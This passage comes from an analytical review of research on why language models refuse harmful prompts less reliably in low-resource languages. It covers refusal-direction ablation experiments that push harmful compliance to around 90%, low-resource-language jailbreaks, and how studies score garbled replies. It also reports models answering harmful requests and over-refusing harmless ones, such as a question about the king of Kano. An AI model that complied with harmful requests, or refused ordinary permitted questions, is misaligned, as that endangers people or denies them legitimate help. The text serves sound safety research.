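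The main measurements come from instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B rather than base models, where a missing refusal signal would mean little. AfriqueQwen, which has extra pretraining in African languages and no safety training, appears only in plots and sample replies.

They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts reappears in another language. At the 16th layer, let r_E be the average activation for harmful English prompts minus the average for harmless ones, and let r_L be the same difference in the target language. The retained component is

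100% × (r_L · r_E) / (r_E · r_E)

A value of 100% means harmful prompts in the target language move as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means they don't move along it, and a negative value means they score lower on it than harmless prompts. The table gives the percentages for the literal translations.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
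| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, and native speakers also judged that Llama refused more appropriately in Swahili than in the other African languages. Cultural rewriting changed no value by more than about three points, and Swahili in Llama stayed at 27.7%.

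Twi retained the most in Mistral and Qwen, even though it probably has the least online text of the four languages. If scarce pretraining text caused the loss, we would expect Twi to retain the least.

A low retained component can arise in two ways, which the formula makes clear when one rewrites it as

100% × cos(r_L, r_E) × ‖r_L‖ / ‖r_E‖

The cosine measures whether the two differences point the same way, and the ratio compares their lengths. Dividing the published retained components by the published cosines shows that the differences in the African languages were 28% to 60% as long as the English one, so harmful and harmless prompts did produce different activations in these languages. But except for Swahili in Llama, the cosines were between −0.15 and 0.14, which means the differences were nearly at right angles to the English one.

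One explanation is that the models represent harm separately in each language. Safety data in Hausa could then still work, because it would build on a Hausa representation of harm, while English data would transfer poorly. Another explanation is that the measured difference has little to do with harm. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, their harmless Twi text from an English–Twi translation corpus, and the rest from collections of instructions in each language. The harmless text therefore differs in topic and form between languages, and those differences affect r_L and r_E.

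The same problem affects their evidence that the models encoded the prompts' meaning. The literal and rewritten versions differed from harmless text in almost the same direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996, and the researchers infer that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both versions. If harmless text is very unlike both versions, that shared contrast will make the two differences look alike whether or not the models encoded what the prompts meant.

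The paper's clearest example is also doubtful. Mistral agreed to help a Swahili speaker find a buyer for stolen goods, and the main text cites this as a case where the model plainly understood the request. But according to a note in the appendix, Mistral failed to understand one version of the request and only partly understood the other. Qwen mistook one Twi prompt for Wolof, a language of Senegal, and replied in French. These failures are easier to explain by poor comprehension than by a missing link between harm and refusal.

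### Directions taken from languages with few refusals

Another kind of experiment takes a refusal direction from one language and removes it while the model answers in another. If refusals then drop sharply, the two languages share at least part of the refusal mechanism. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, ran this test in 14 languages and introduced the PolyRefuse prompts that Aziz and colleagues later extended. In the title, "safety-aligned" languages are those in which the model reliably refuses harmful prompts.

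Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts transferred to almost every other language. Removing any of them raised compliance, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers, to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages. The direction computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to most other languages, though it did better in Gemma 2 9B, the model that refused most often in Yoruba. Before any intervention, Gemma complied with 56.6% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 74.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

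Transfer into Yoruba worked better than transfer out of it. Removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so its refusals there depended heavily on the English mechanism. Adding the direction cut compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, but cut it to zero in most other languages. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

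*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, by Anastasiia Ivanova, adds three low-resource languages to the test: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). Ivanova translated PolyRefuse with Google's commercial translation service and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

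When compliance starts at 92%, removing a refusal direction can't raise it much. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the available room each removal used up:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A value of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, and 0 means no change. Each row of the table is the language the direction was taken from, and each column is the language of the prompts.

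| Direction from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Removing the English direction eliminated most of the few refusals that Qwen gave in Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed English refusals and made Qwen refuse more often in Bashkir. The large negative values exaggerate the change because Qwen gave so few refusals to begin with. For example, −1.30 represents a fall in compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%.

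The direction from Tajik raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to change refusals reliably in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. Qwen seems to have encoded part of the shared refusal signal in Tajik, even though it refused only 8% of harmful Tajik prompts.

The procedure may explain some of the weakness. Wang and colleagues computed each direction only from harmful prompts that the model leaned towards refusing, then picked the layer and token position where removing the direction reduced refusal most. In a language with hardly any refusals, there are few such prompts and little refusal to reduce. A poor Bashkir direction may therefore result from a lack of Bashkir refusals rather than a failure to detect harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, citing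 evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately and that they recognise harm first.

Ivanova also used the silhouette score to compare how tightly harmful and harmless prompts clustered. The score fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. A score near zero means that the groups overlap heavily, so the drop appears to directly support the pretraining view, but the score does not track safety reliably. In the earlier study, Llama's score was higher in Yoruba (0.317) than in German (0.218), although Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

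The choice of layer also matters. The English direction came from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to it. Bashkir matched English best at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik did so at around layers 20 to 25. A measurement at one fixed layer, like the retained components above, can therefore miss a signal at other layers. However, all of Ivanova's results come from one model. She is also not a native speaker of any of the three target languages, and checked the translations through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian.

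### How both findings can be true

A model can lose 90% of the English signal and still separate harmful from harmless prompts well. Suppose each prompt gets a score along the English direction. In English, harmless prompts average 0, harmful ones average 10, and the model refuses anything above 5. In a low-resource language, harmless prompts still average 0, but harmful ones average only 1. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

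The retained component is 1/10, or 10%, which sounds like a near-total loss. The gap between the scores of a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The AUC is the chance that this gap is above zero:

AUC = Φ( d / (σ√2) ) = Φ( 1 / 0.71 ) ≈ 0.92

Here d is the distance between the averages, σ is the standard deviation within each group, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The model practically never refuses, even though an AUC of 0.92 means its scores separate harmful from harmless prompts well, because a harmful prompt would have to score eight standard deviations above its group's average to reach the refusal threshold of 5.

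The same scores support both findings because the retained component compares the signal with its size in English, while AUC compares it with the variation within the language. Neither measures where the scores fall relative to the model's threshold.

Here a few dozen prompts could help by resetting the threshold. Moving it from 5 to 0.5 would catch about 84% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 16% of harmless ones. More examples would place the threshold more precisely, but they couldn't improve on that trade-off, because the two groups overlap. Doing better would take a stronger signal, which might come from retraining the model or from more text in the language.

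### What the example does not explain

The example assumes that the low-resource language weakens the signal without changing its direction, and that harmless prompts score 0 in both languages. Oppong and colleagues found nearly the opposite of the first assumption, because their difference vectors were fairly long but pointed in other directions. The second assumption matters because the retained component doesn't change when all scores shift equally. If every score in the low-resource language rose by 4.5, the retained component would still be 10%, but 84% of harmful prompts would now exceed the original threshold of 5. If every score rose by 6, the model would refuse nearly every prompt. Predicting the refusal rate from a low retained component therefore also requires knowing the size of the shift.

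Negative values are harder to reconcile with a high AUC, because under the example's assumptions a negative retained component means an AUC below 0.5. Oppong and colleagues report negative values for literal Amharic prompts in Llama and for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen, whereas Aziz and colleagues found AUC well above 0.5 in every low-resource language they tested in those models. The two results can't both describe the same prompts scored on the same direction.

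The studies differ in several ways that could account for this.

| Study | Models | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Translated PolyRefuse | Translations of one English set | Ten high-resource languages |
| Oppong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Do-Not-Answer, corrected and rewritten by native speakers | Different source in different languages | English |
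| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Translated PolyRefuse | Translations of one English set | Each language in turn |

The prompts are the most likely reason the Qwen results differ. The model and layer can't be the main reason, since Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. The harmful prompts in PolyRefuse are blunt, while Do-Not-Answer includes milder questions, such as whether the model can prescribe antidepressants. If the harmless Swahili text scored high on the English direction because of its format, the retained component would be negative even if Qwen recognised the harmful questions.

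The choice of languages also limits the comparison. Only Swahili and Amharic appear in both of these studies, and Ivanova's three languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, appear in neither. Those three also differ greatly in how much help a model can get from a close relative such as Russian or Persian.

The example also assumes that the distance between the averages measures harm rather than topic or wording. Balani and Panda found further signs that superficial cues help separate harmful from harmless prompts in easy comparisons. Prompt length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.688 on the easy English prompts, but only 0.534 on the hard ones, where harmless questions sound dangerous. In the multilingual model Aya Expanse, a classifier worked best on the easy prompts at the third of 32 layers, where a model has done little processing, and on the hard ones at the 20th.

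On hard prompts, their AUC for Qwen was 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. In the example's units, with a standard deviation of 0.5, those correspond to averages about 0.56 apart in Swahili and 0.11 apart in Amharic. The 95% range for the Amharic AUC is 0.496 to 0.601, which includes 0.5, the score for pure guessing. A new threshold would do little for Amharic prompts like these. Refusal examples could still teach the model to react to dangerous words, but it would then refuse many harmless questions that contain them.

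Tokenization, as well as poor comprehension, could weaken the signal. Tokenizers often split words in low-resource languages into many fragments, which could blur the signal by the time the model reaches the last token. In Qwen, the hard prompts averaged 8.2 tokens per English word in Telugu, 5.3 in Hindi and 5.2 in Amharic. Hindi's AUC stayed far higher than Amharic's despite nearly identical fragmentation, so fragmentation alone can't explain the loss.

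*Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, also examined the activations of three models and found that harmful and harmless prompts were closer together in lower-resource languages. Later layers didn't restore the separation. A simple classifier could still detect harm in all but the very lowest-resource languages. In the lowest-resource group, some failures occurred because the model didn't represent the harm, as the pretraining view predicts. In other languages, models often represented the harm but answered anyway.

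### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Nobody has yet closely examined activations on such pairs written by native speakers of several low-resource languages. Oppong and colleagues have harmful prompts that native speakers checked, but no matching harmless ones. The templates that Neuwinger and colleagues filled with either harmful or harmless terms would supply close pairs in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. Researchers would also need pairs where the harm depends on the whole sentence, not on a few telling words.

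The experiment would also need a separate comprehension score for each prompt, which could come from the English summaries that Nawal and colleagues asked for. Researchers could then calculate one AUC for the prompts the model understood and another for those it didn't. If matched pairs were separable only when the model understood them, better comprehension would be the priority. If the model understood a harmful prompt, distinguished it from its harmless counterpart and answered it anyway, the problem would be that recognizing harm didn't lead to refusal. High AUC on prompts the model misunderstood would suggest that dangerous vocabulary was still raising the score.

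The biggest gap in the evidence is for languages with almost no pretraining data. Swahili and Amharic have news sites, Wikipedias and a good deal of other text online, so results in those languages are weak evidence about Kamba. *LSR*, a benchmark for West African languages, includes Igala, which has about two million speakers and is missing from the major multilingual benchmarks. Its author, Godwin Abuh Faruna, wrote the Igala prompts directly in the language instead of translating them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 35% of them, compared with about 90% of the English prompts.

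That result can't show whether Gemini represented the harm. The test used only 14 prompts per language, and they weren't matched. The English prompts were blunt requests for help with killing or poisoning, while the Igala prompts framed similar requests as folklore or history. Faruna identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal in Igala could count as compliance. Gemini's activations aren't public either. Repeating the test on an open model with matched Igala pairs would come much closer to answering the question. If AUC stayed near 0.5 at every layer, refusal examples in Igala could teach that model little beyond refusing prompts that contain certain words, or refusing all prompts in Igala.

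## Whether refusal scores measure safety or failure to understand

Faruna's test of Gemini in Igala may have counted some refusals as compliance, because Faruna looked mainly for English phrases. Researchers who check only for harmful help will make the opposite mistake and score a model as safe when it writes nonsense in Hausa. Depending on how they score such replies, researchers can miss a real improvement from added safety data or report one that never happened.

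### A perfect score in Hausa

The clearest example comes from *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, which is separate from the group's review of 50 studies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Aziz and colleagues examined, on safety data in Hausa. They took 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of prompts with paired responses, and translated the prompts and responses with Google Translate. Human editors then corrected 3,000 of the examples by fixing the grammar, restoring harmful meaning that the translation had softened, adjusting the formality and replacing Western organisations with local ones. The other 7,000 were not edited.

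The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000, then applied direct preference optimisation to each. They tested every version on 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones written by native speakers. Gemini rated the safety of responses to the harmful prompts, the helpfulness of responses to the harmless ones, and the quality of the Hausa in both. The last two columns of the table are scores out of 100, in which a middling response counts half.

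| Version | Harmful prompts "refused" (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Helpfulness | Fluency on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, corrected data | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned, all data | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Corrected data, then preference training | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| All data, then preference training | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

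The untuned model could get its perfect score without refusing anything, because Gemini was instructed to mark a response safe if it declined the request or merely contained harmless information. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model repeated words from the question and described the shop. Gemini rated 96.2% of the model's responses to harmful prompts as low-quality Hausa and only 0.4% as high-quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model looked safe because it could barely write the language.

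The quality ratings suggest that the safety data helped, although the refusal score could not show an improvement because it was already at its ceiling. Among responses to harmful prompts, the share with at least medium-quality Hausa rose from 3.8% to 32% with the corrected data and to 45% with all the data. In response to the candle question, the version trained on corrected data told the user not to steal and warned of legal trouble.

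Fine-tuning on the corrected data also raised over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts the model refused, from 9.6% to 40.5%. One refused prompt asked for the name of the king of Kano. Over-refusal probably rose because every training prompt came from a category of harm, so the data included no ordinary questions with answers. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples brought over-refusal down to 24.5% and improved the model's Hausa.

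The noisy data helped here, which counts against poor translation as the explanation for the failure of safety training. But the larger set differs from the smaller one in both quality and size. The researchers didn't train a version on 3,000 uncorrected examples, so the experiment can't show whether the human corrections were worth the effort.

Lemofouet and colleagues interpret the last two rows as a trade-off, in which preference training makes refusals more precise but reduces fluency. A simpler explanation is that preference training undid the fine-tuning. Over-refusal, helpfulness and fluency all returned almost exactly to the untuned model's values. Like the untuned model, both preference-trained versions wrote about the candle shop without refusing and answered a short question about a Hausa food mostly in Chinese. The same pattern would appear if the preference training had started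 from the untuned model by mistake, though the researchers report that it started from the fine-tuned ones.

The researchers also scored fluency on harmless prompts, but they say the scores for the four trained versions have yet to be confirmed against the raw logs, so the table omits them. The over-refusal and helpfulness figures are inconsistent with each other. Each response to a harmless prompt was labelled helpful, partial or refused. If the untuned model refused only 9.6% of these prompts, the other 90.4% of its responses were at least partial, and its helpfulness score should be at least 45. The published score is 25.6, and every other row has the same problem. The 9.6% figure is also impossible with 200 prompts, because it would mean 19.2 refusals.

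Another weakness is that no native speakers checked the ratings from Gemini, which served as the judge. The published examples show that it could rate a fluent answer highly even when the answer was wrong. For example, the version trained on all the data gave a wrong name for the king of Kano, and Gemini rated the answer helpful and high-quality.

### How studies count a garbled reply

The untuned model's 100% score in Hausa could have been close to zero if garbled replies had counted as non-refusals. Aziz and colleagues counted them that way and found that the same model refused between 4.4% and 43.5% of harmful prompts in six other low-resource languages. Their prompts also differed, but the counting rule probably explains much of the gap.

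Other studies score failures to understand differently. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova defines compliance as everything that isn't a refusal, so nonsense in Tajik or Bashkir could raise the compliance rate. Shen and colleagues leave irrelevant replies out of the harmful rate. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), the paper that made the gap widely known, classifies nonsensical replies as "unclear" but counts a statement that the model doesn't understand the language as a rejection.

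Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts and produces 20 refusals, 20 harmful answers and 60 garbled replies. One kind of training teaches it to refuse 30 of the prompts it previously gave garbled replies to. Another only damages its writing, so that 15 of the 20 harmful answers also become garbled.

| Score | Before | After learning to refuse | After losing fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, with garbled replies counted as refusals | 80% | 80% | 95% |
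| Compliance rate, with garbled replies counted as compliance | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Harmful rate, with garbled replies left out | 50% | 29% | 20% |
| Harmful answers as a share of all prompts | 20% | 20% | 5% |

In the first and last rows, the useful training appears to do nothing and the damaging training looks like a success. The harmful rate improves in both cases, and improves more after the damaging training. The compliance rate is accurate for these two cases, but it greatly overstates how dangerous the model is before training, because three-quarters of its "compliance" is nonsense. Researchers can avoid this confusion by publishing all three counts.

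*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for English and seven African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Chichewa and isiXhosa. GPT-4.1 labelled each response as harmful, refused or deflected, where a deflected response neither helps nor refuses. All seven African languages have more than ten million speakers, and the researchers deliberately left out languages with extremely little text. These are some of the results, as percentages of harmful prompts.

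| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4 | 23.1 | 9.0 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |

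GPT-3.5 was as safe in the African languages as in English when measured by harmful answers alone, but less than a third as safe when measured by refusals. Neither measure shows that nearly half its responses in those languages did not address the prompt.

Poor comprehension, the main cause Akinode and colleagues give for deflection, can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful prompts in English, which it certainly understands, so some deflections may be deliberate attempts to steer the user elsewhere. The label separates deflections from refusals but doesn't identify their cause.

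Nawal and colleagues sorted non-harmful responses more finely, in a setting where the model could open a web page that gave harmful help. In one test, the request was in English, but the page was in Igbo or Swahili and the model had to answer in that language. For the four small open models, only 17.9% of the non-harmful answers were genuine refusals, while 79.2% were complaints about the language or failures to produce a usable answer. The latter share falls to 62.5% without the vague answers, which may have been deliberately unhelpful. In the larger and commercial models, between 70.4% and 90.9% of the non-harmful answers were genuine refusals. A language model did all the sorting, and nobody checked it by hand.

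So a low harm score in Swahili usually reflects refusal in a capable model and often reflects failure in a weak one.

### Harmful answers per 100 prompts

The same distinction changes the meaning of the Llama 2 results that Shen and colleagues reported. Irrelevant replies made up most of what several of their models wrote, and multiplying the harmful rate by the following rate brings them back into the count:

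harmful answers per 100 prompts = 100 × following rate × harmful rate

For the model after mixed-language fine-tuning, this gives 100 × 0.282 × 0.706, or about 20, in the low-resource languages. The number of refusals is the number of relevant answers minus the number of harmful ones. The results are approximate because they multiply averages over five languages. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

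| Model | High-resource: harmful | High-resource: refused | High-resource: irrelevant | Low-resource: harmful | Low-resource: refused | Low-resource: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26 | 7 | 67 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Mixed-language fine-tuning | 22 | 16 | 62 | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 11 | 66 | 18 | 5 | 76 |
| Meta's chat model | 32 | 58 | 9 | 21 | 16 | 63 |

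None of these models gave more harmful answers in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. After fine-tuning, the numbers were about 20 in the low-resource languages and 22 in the high-resource ones, too close to tell apart using averages like these. Meta's chat model gave about 21 harmful answers in the low-resource languages and 32 in the high-resource ones, although its published harmful rates, 57.0% and 35.6% respectively, suggest the reverse.

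Mixed-language fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate in low-resource languages by 9.8 points, but the table shows that the number of harmful answers stayed at about 20 per 100 prompts. The whole improvement came from about three more refusals per 100 prompts, while irrelevant replies fell by about the same number. In high-resource languages, harmful answers fell by about four and refusals rose by nearly nine. This supports the pretraining view, because safety data that doesn't reduce the number of harmful answers has achieved little in practice.

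In the high-resource languages, Meta's training cut the harmful rate among relevant replies by more than half, yet harmful answers rose from about 26 to 32 per 100 prompts. The base model rarely gave a relevant reply, whereas the chat model gave one to 91% of prompts. A model can therefore become much better at refusing and still give more harmful answers, because it has also become more competent.

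GPT-4 gave between 0 and 2 harmful answers per 100 prompts in the high-resource languages, where failure to understand doesn't explain the low counts. In Hausa it gave about 24, since 76% of its replies were relevant and 32% of those were harmful. The other low-resource languages ranged from about 18 in Kamba and Halh Mongolian to 27 in Igbo, with an average of 22. These figures are exact apart from rounding, because each uses the two rates for a single language. Multiplying GPT-4's average rates also gives 22, which supports the shortcut used in the table.

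GPT-4 does more harm in low-resource languages, but the weaker Llama 2 models don't. The Llama 2 models refused a smaller share of the prompts they engaged with in those languages, but they engaged with so few that they didn't do more harm overall. GPT-4 understood enough Hausa to help and often didn't refuse. Even when a model appears to comply, its answer may contain little usable content. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), GPT-4's full answers in Scots Gaelic were generally empty or incoherent.

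More recent models show the same split. When Nawal and colleagues translated the request itself and the model opened the page, the harmful share of answers from four commercial models rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in four lower-resource languages. For the four small open models, it fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. The small models' estimated refusals stayed near 25% of answers, while their estimated failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

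Another comparison in the same study, excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, suggests why. On requests that the small models had understood in a separate test, the share of harmful responses was about the same in the lower-resource languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%). On requests they hadn't understood, it was 53.7% in the lower-resource languages and 63.8% in English. The models' apparent safety came from the prompts they couldn't follow, so improving their Igbo without teaching them to refuse would probably remove it.

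### When the language itself triggers the refusal

A model can also refuse a prompt because it is in Yoruba, regardless of its content. These refusals are harder to spot than nonsense because each response is a proper refusal and the refusal score on harmful prompts goes up.

Qwen2.5-7B seems to refuse many Yoruba prompts without understanding them. Aziz and colleagues found that the model, without any repair, refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, more than in any of the other five low-resource languages. By that score, it is safest in Yoruba. But it also refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba prompts, so its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, was only 3.7 points. In Swahili it refused just 22.9% of harmful prompts but only 9.0% of harmless ones, for a selectivity of 13.9 points.

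Some simple algebra shows why selectivity exposes the problem. Let a be the share of prompts that a model refuses because of the language alone. Among the rest, let h be the share of harmful prompts it refuses and n the share of harmless ones. Then

harmful refusal = a + (1 − a)h

over-refusal = a + (1 − a)n

selectivity = (1 − a)(h − n)

Let a be the share of prompts a model refuses because of the language alone, and let h and n be its refusal rates on the remaining harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting the overall harmless refusal rate from the harmful one cancels the a added to both and leaves a selectivity of (1 − a)(h − n). If h is 0.3 and both n and a are zero, the model refuses 30% of harmful prompts and has a selectivity of 30 percentage points. Safety data that only raised a to 0.4 would nearly double harmful refusal, to 58%, but cut selectivity to 18 points.

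With one of the earlier steering methods that Aziz and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B refused 91.3% of harmful prompts in Burmese and 92.2% of harmless ones. Judged only on harmful prompts, this method would rank as the best treatment in the study for that model and language, ahead of the researchers' own repair at 46.7%. Training can have a milder version of the same effect. After the template-based safety training, Olmo began refusing nearly half of harmless Swahili prompts.

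English can also be the language that triggers refusals. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about people from various groups when they were in English and none when they were in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts that mentioned a "Black person". The researchers suggest that it was reacting to particular English words rather than to the meaning. If so, the same reaction could add to refusals of harmful English prompts, and part of the gap in refusals between English and Swahili would come from crude word-matching that doesn't affect Swahili prompts.

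Selectivity can also be misleading, as the Hausa study shows. Under that study's definition of refusal, the untuned model has the best selectivity of the five versions, at 90.4 points, because its nonsense responses to harmful prompts all count as refusals. A rough correction is to count a response to a harmful prompt as a refusal only if it is in at least medium-quality Hausa. Selectivity is then about −6 for the untuned model, −9 after fine-tuning on the corrected data and 20 after fine-tuning on everything. The problems with the over-refusal figures make these numbers unreliable, but the change in ranking shows how much selectivity depends on the definition of refusal.

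Selectivity also depends on how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. Akinode and colleagues provide a well-matched set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on similar subjects, which translators corrected in each of the seven languages. One pair consists of a harmful request for a guide to cheating in online exams and a harmless request for a guide to getting an edge in them.

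### Testing without asking the model to write

Researchers can avoid garbled replies by not asking for replies at all. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied whether models agree with users' opinions, including harmful ones, in 38 languages. They gave the model a prompt x with two ready-made responses, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and computed for each

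S = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the response, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The response with the higher S counts as the model's preference. On the most sensitive topics, several models preferred agreement more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

The method rules out weak writing as an explanation, but not weak comprehension. An agreeing response probably repeats more words from the prompt, and repetition can make a text more probable even when the model doesn't understand the words. The results for other topics fit this explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, agreement was higher in these scarcer languages than in high-resource ones by 19.8 points on the most sensitive topics and 18.2 points on neutral ones, so most of the increase can't be a specific loss of safety.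 A similar test of refusal would be useful if it also included harmless prompts, but it couldn't replace reading what the model writes.

### What a trial should report

A trial of safety data in a language that a model barely understands should report at least the following, for each language separately and both before and after training:

1. **Every outcome on harmful prompts.** The shares of all prompts that drew a genuine refusal, a harmful answer, a complaint about the language, and an unusable or off-topic reply should add up to 100%.
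2. **The same outcomes on closely matched harmless prompts.** These give over-refusal and selectivity, as well as the share of ordinary questions that the model still answers usefully.
3. **Comprehension of the same prompts.** Asking the model to summarise each request in English, as Nawal and colleagues did, lets researchers see whether training helped on prompts the model understood, on those it didn't, or on both.
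4. **The language and quality of the replies.** Researchers should count refusals in English separately from refusals in the target language.
5. **Agreement between the automated judge and native speakers.** Akinode and colleagues found that this agreement was worse in lower-resource languages, so a figure for English or an average over many languages isn't enough.

This is feasible for a single language. Testing 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts before and after training would produce 400 replies. Having three native speakers label each reply would produce 1,200 labels, compared with the 4,500 that Akinode and colleagues collected to check their judge in six languages. A sample of 100 prompts gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a rate near 50%. That is precise enough to detect a change as large as the rise in over-refusal in Hausa, but not to distinguish 20 harmful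 answers per 100 prompts from 22.

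## Whether more pretraining text makes a model safer in a language

If a model learns little from safety examples in Igbo because its pretraining data included too little Igbo, it should learn more from the same examples after continued pretraining on raw Igbo text. This is the most direct prediction of the view that pretraining is the bottleneck, and developers can test it.

More text could also make a model more dangerous. In the u × r model, u is the share of harmful prompts that a model understands and r is the share of those that it refuses. The share that gets a harmful answer is then

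u × (1 − r)

If extra Igbo text raises u from 0.3 to 0.9 while r stays at 0.5, harmful answers and refusals both rise from 15% to 45%, because the model now understands requests that it used to misread. To keep harmful answers at 15%, r would have to rise to 0.83.

### The test on ALMA

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 7B further pretrained on multilingual text to improve translation. They gave ALMA and the original Llama 2 the same mixed-language safety fine-tuning. The last column of the table is the harmful rate multiplied by the following rate, so it is approximate.

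| Languages | Model | Harmful rate (%) | Following rate (%) | Harmful answers per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Llama 2 | 70.6 | 28.2 | 19.9 |
| Low-resource | ALMA | 68.2 | 29.8 | 20.3 |
| High-resource | Llama 2 | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |
| High-resource | ALMA | 55.0 | 40.0 | 22.0 |

The researchers conclude that more low-resource text in pretraining can ease the problem somewhat. But the number of harmful answers hardly changed in either group. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

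The improvement could also be due to chance. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, which has about 500. Even if the researchers used all of them in all five low-resource languages, each model would have given only 700 to 750 relevant replies in those languages. With that many replies, the difference between two harmful rates has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points.

The test also lacks a baseline. If the bottleneck view is right, safety data should lower the harmful rate more after extra pretraining. Checking this requires ALMA's harmful rate before safety fine-tuning, but Shen and colleagues report only the rate afterwards. If ALMA's rate was already 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's before fine-tuning, the safety data lowered both rates by the same amount.

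It's also unclear how much ALMA's exposure to the tested languages increased, because Shen and colleagues don't report how much text it was trained on in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian or Urdu. They write that ALMA was trained on FLORES-200, the translation test set, but that set has only about 3,000 sentences per language, far too few to teach a model Kamba. If ALMA's training added almost no text in these languages, the experiment compared two models that were about equally bad at them, and its small effect is no evidence against the bottleneck view either.

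Shen and colleagues attribute the reward model's chance-level accuracy in low-resource languages to pretraining. Their test would have been stronger if they had also trained a reward model on ALMA to see whether accuracy rose above 50%.

### Models adapted to particular languages

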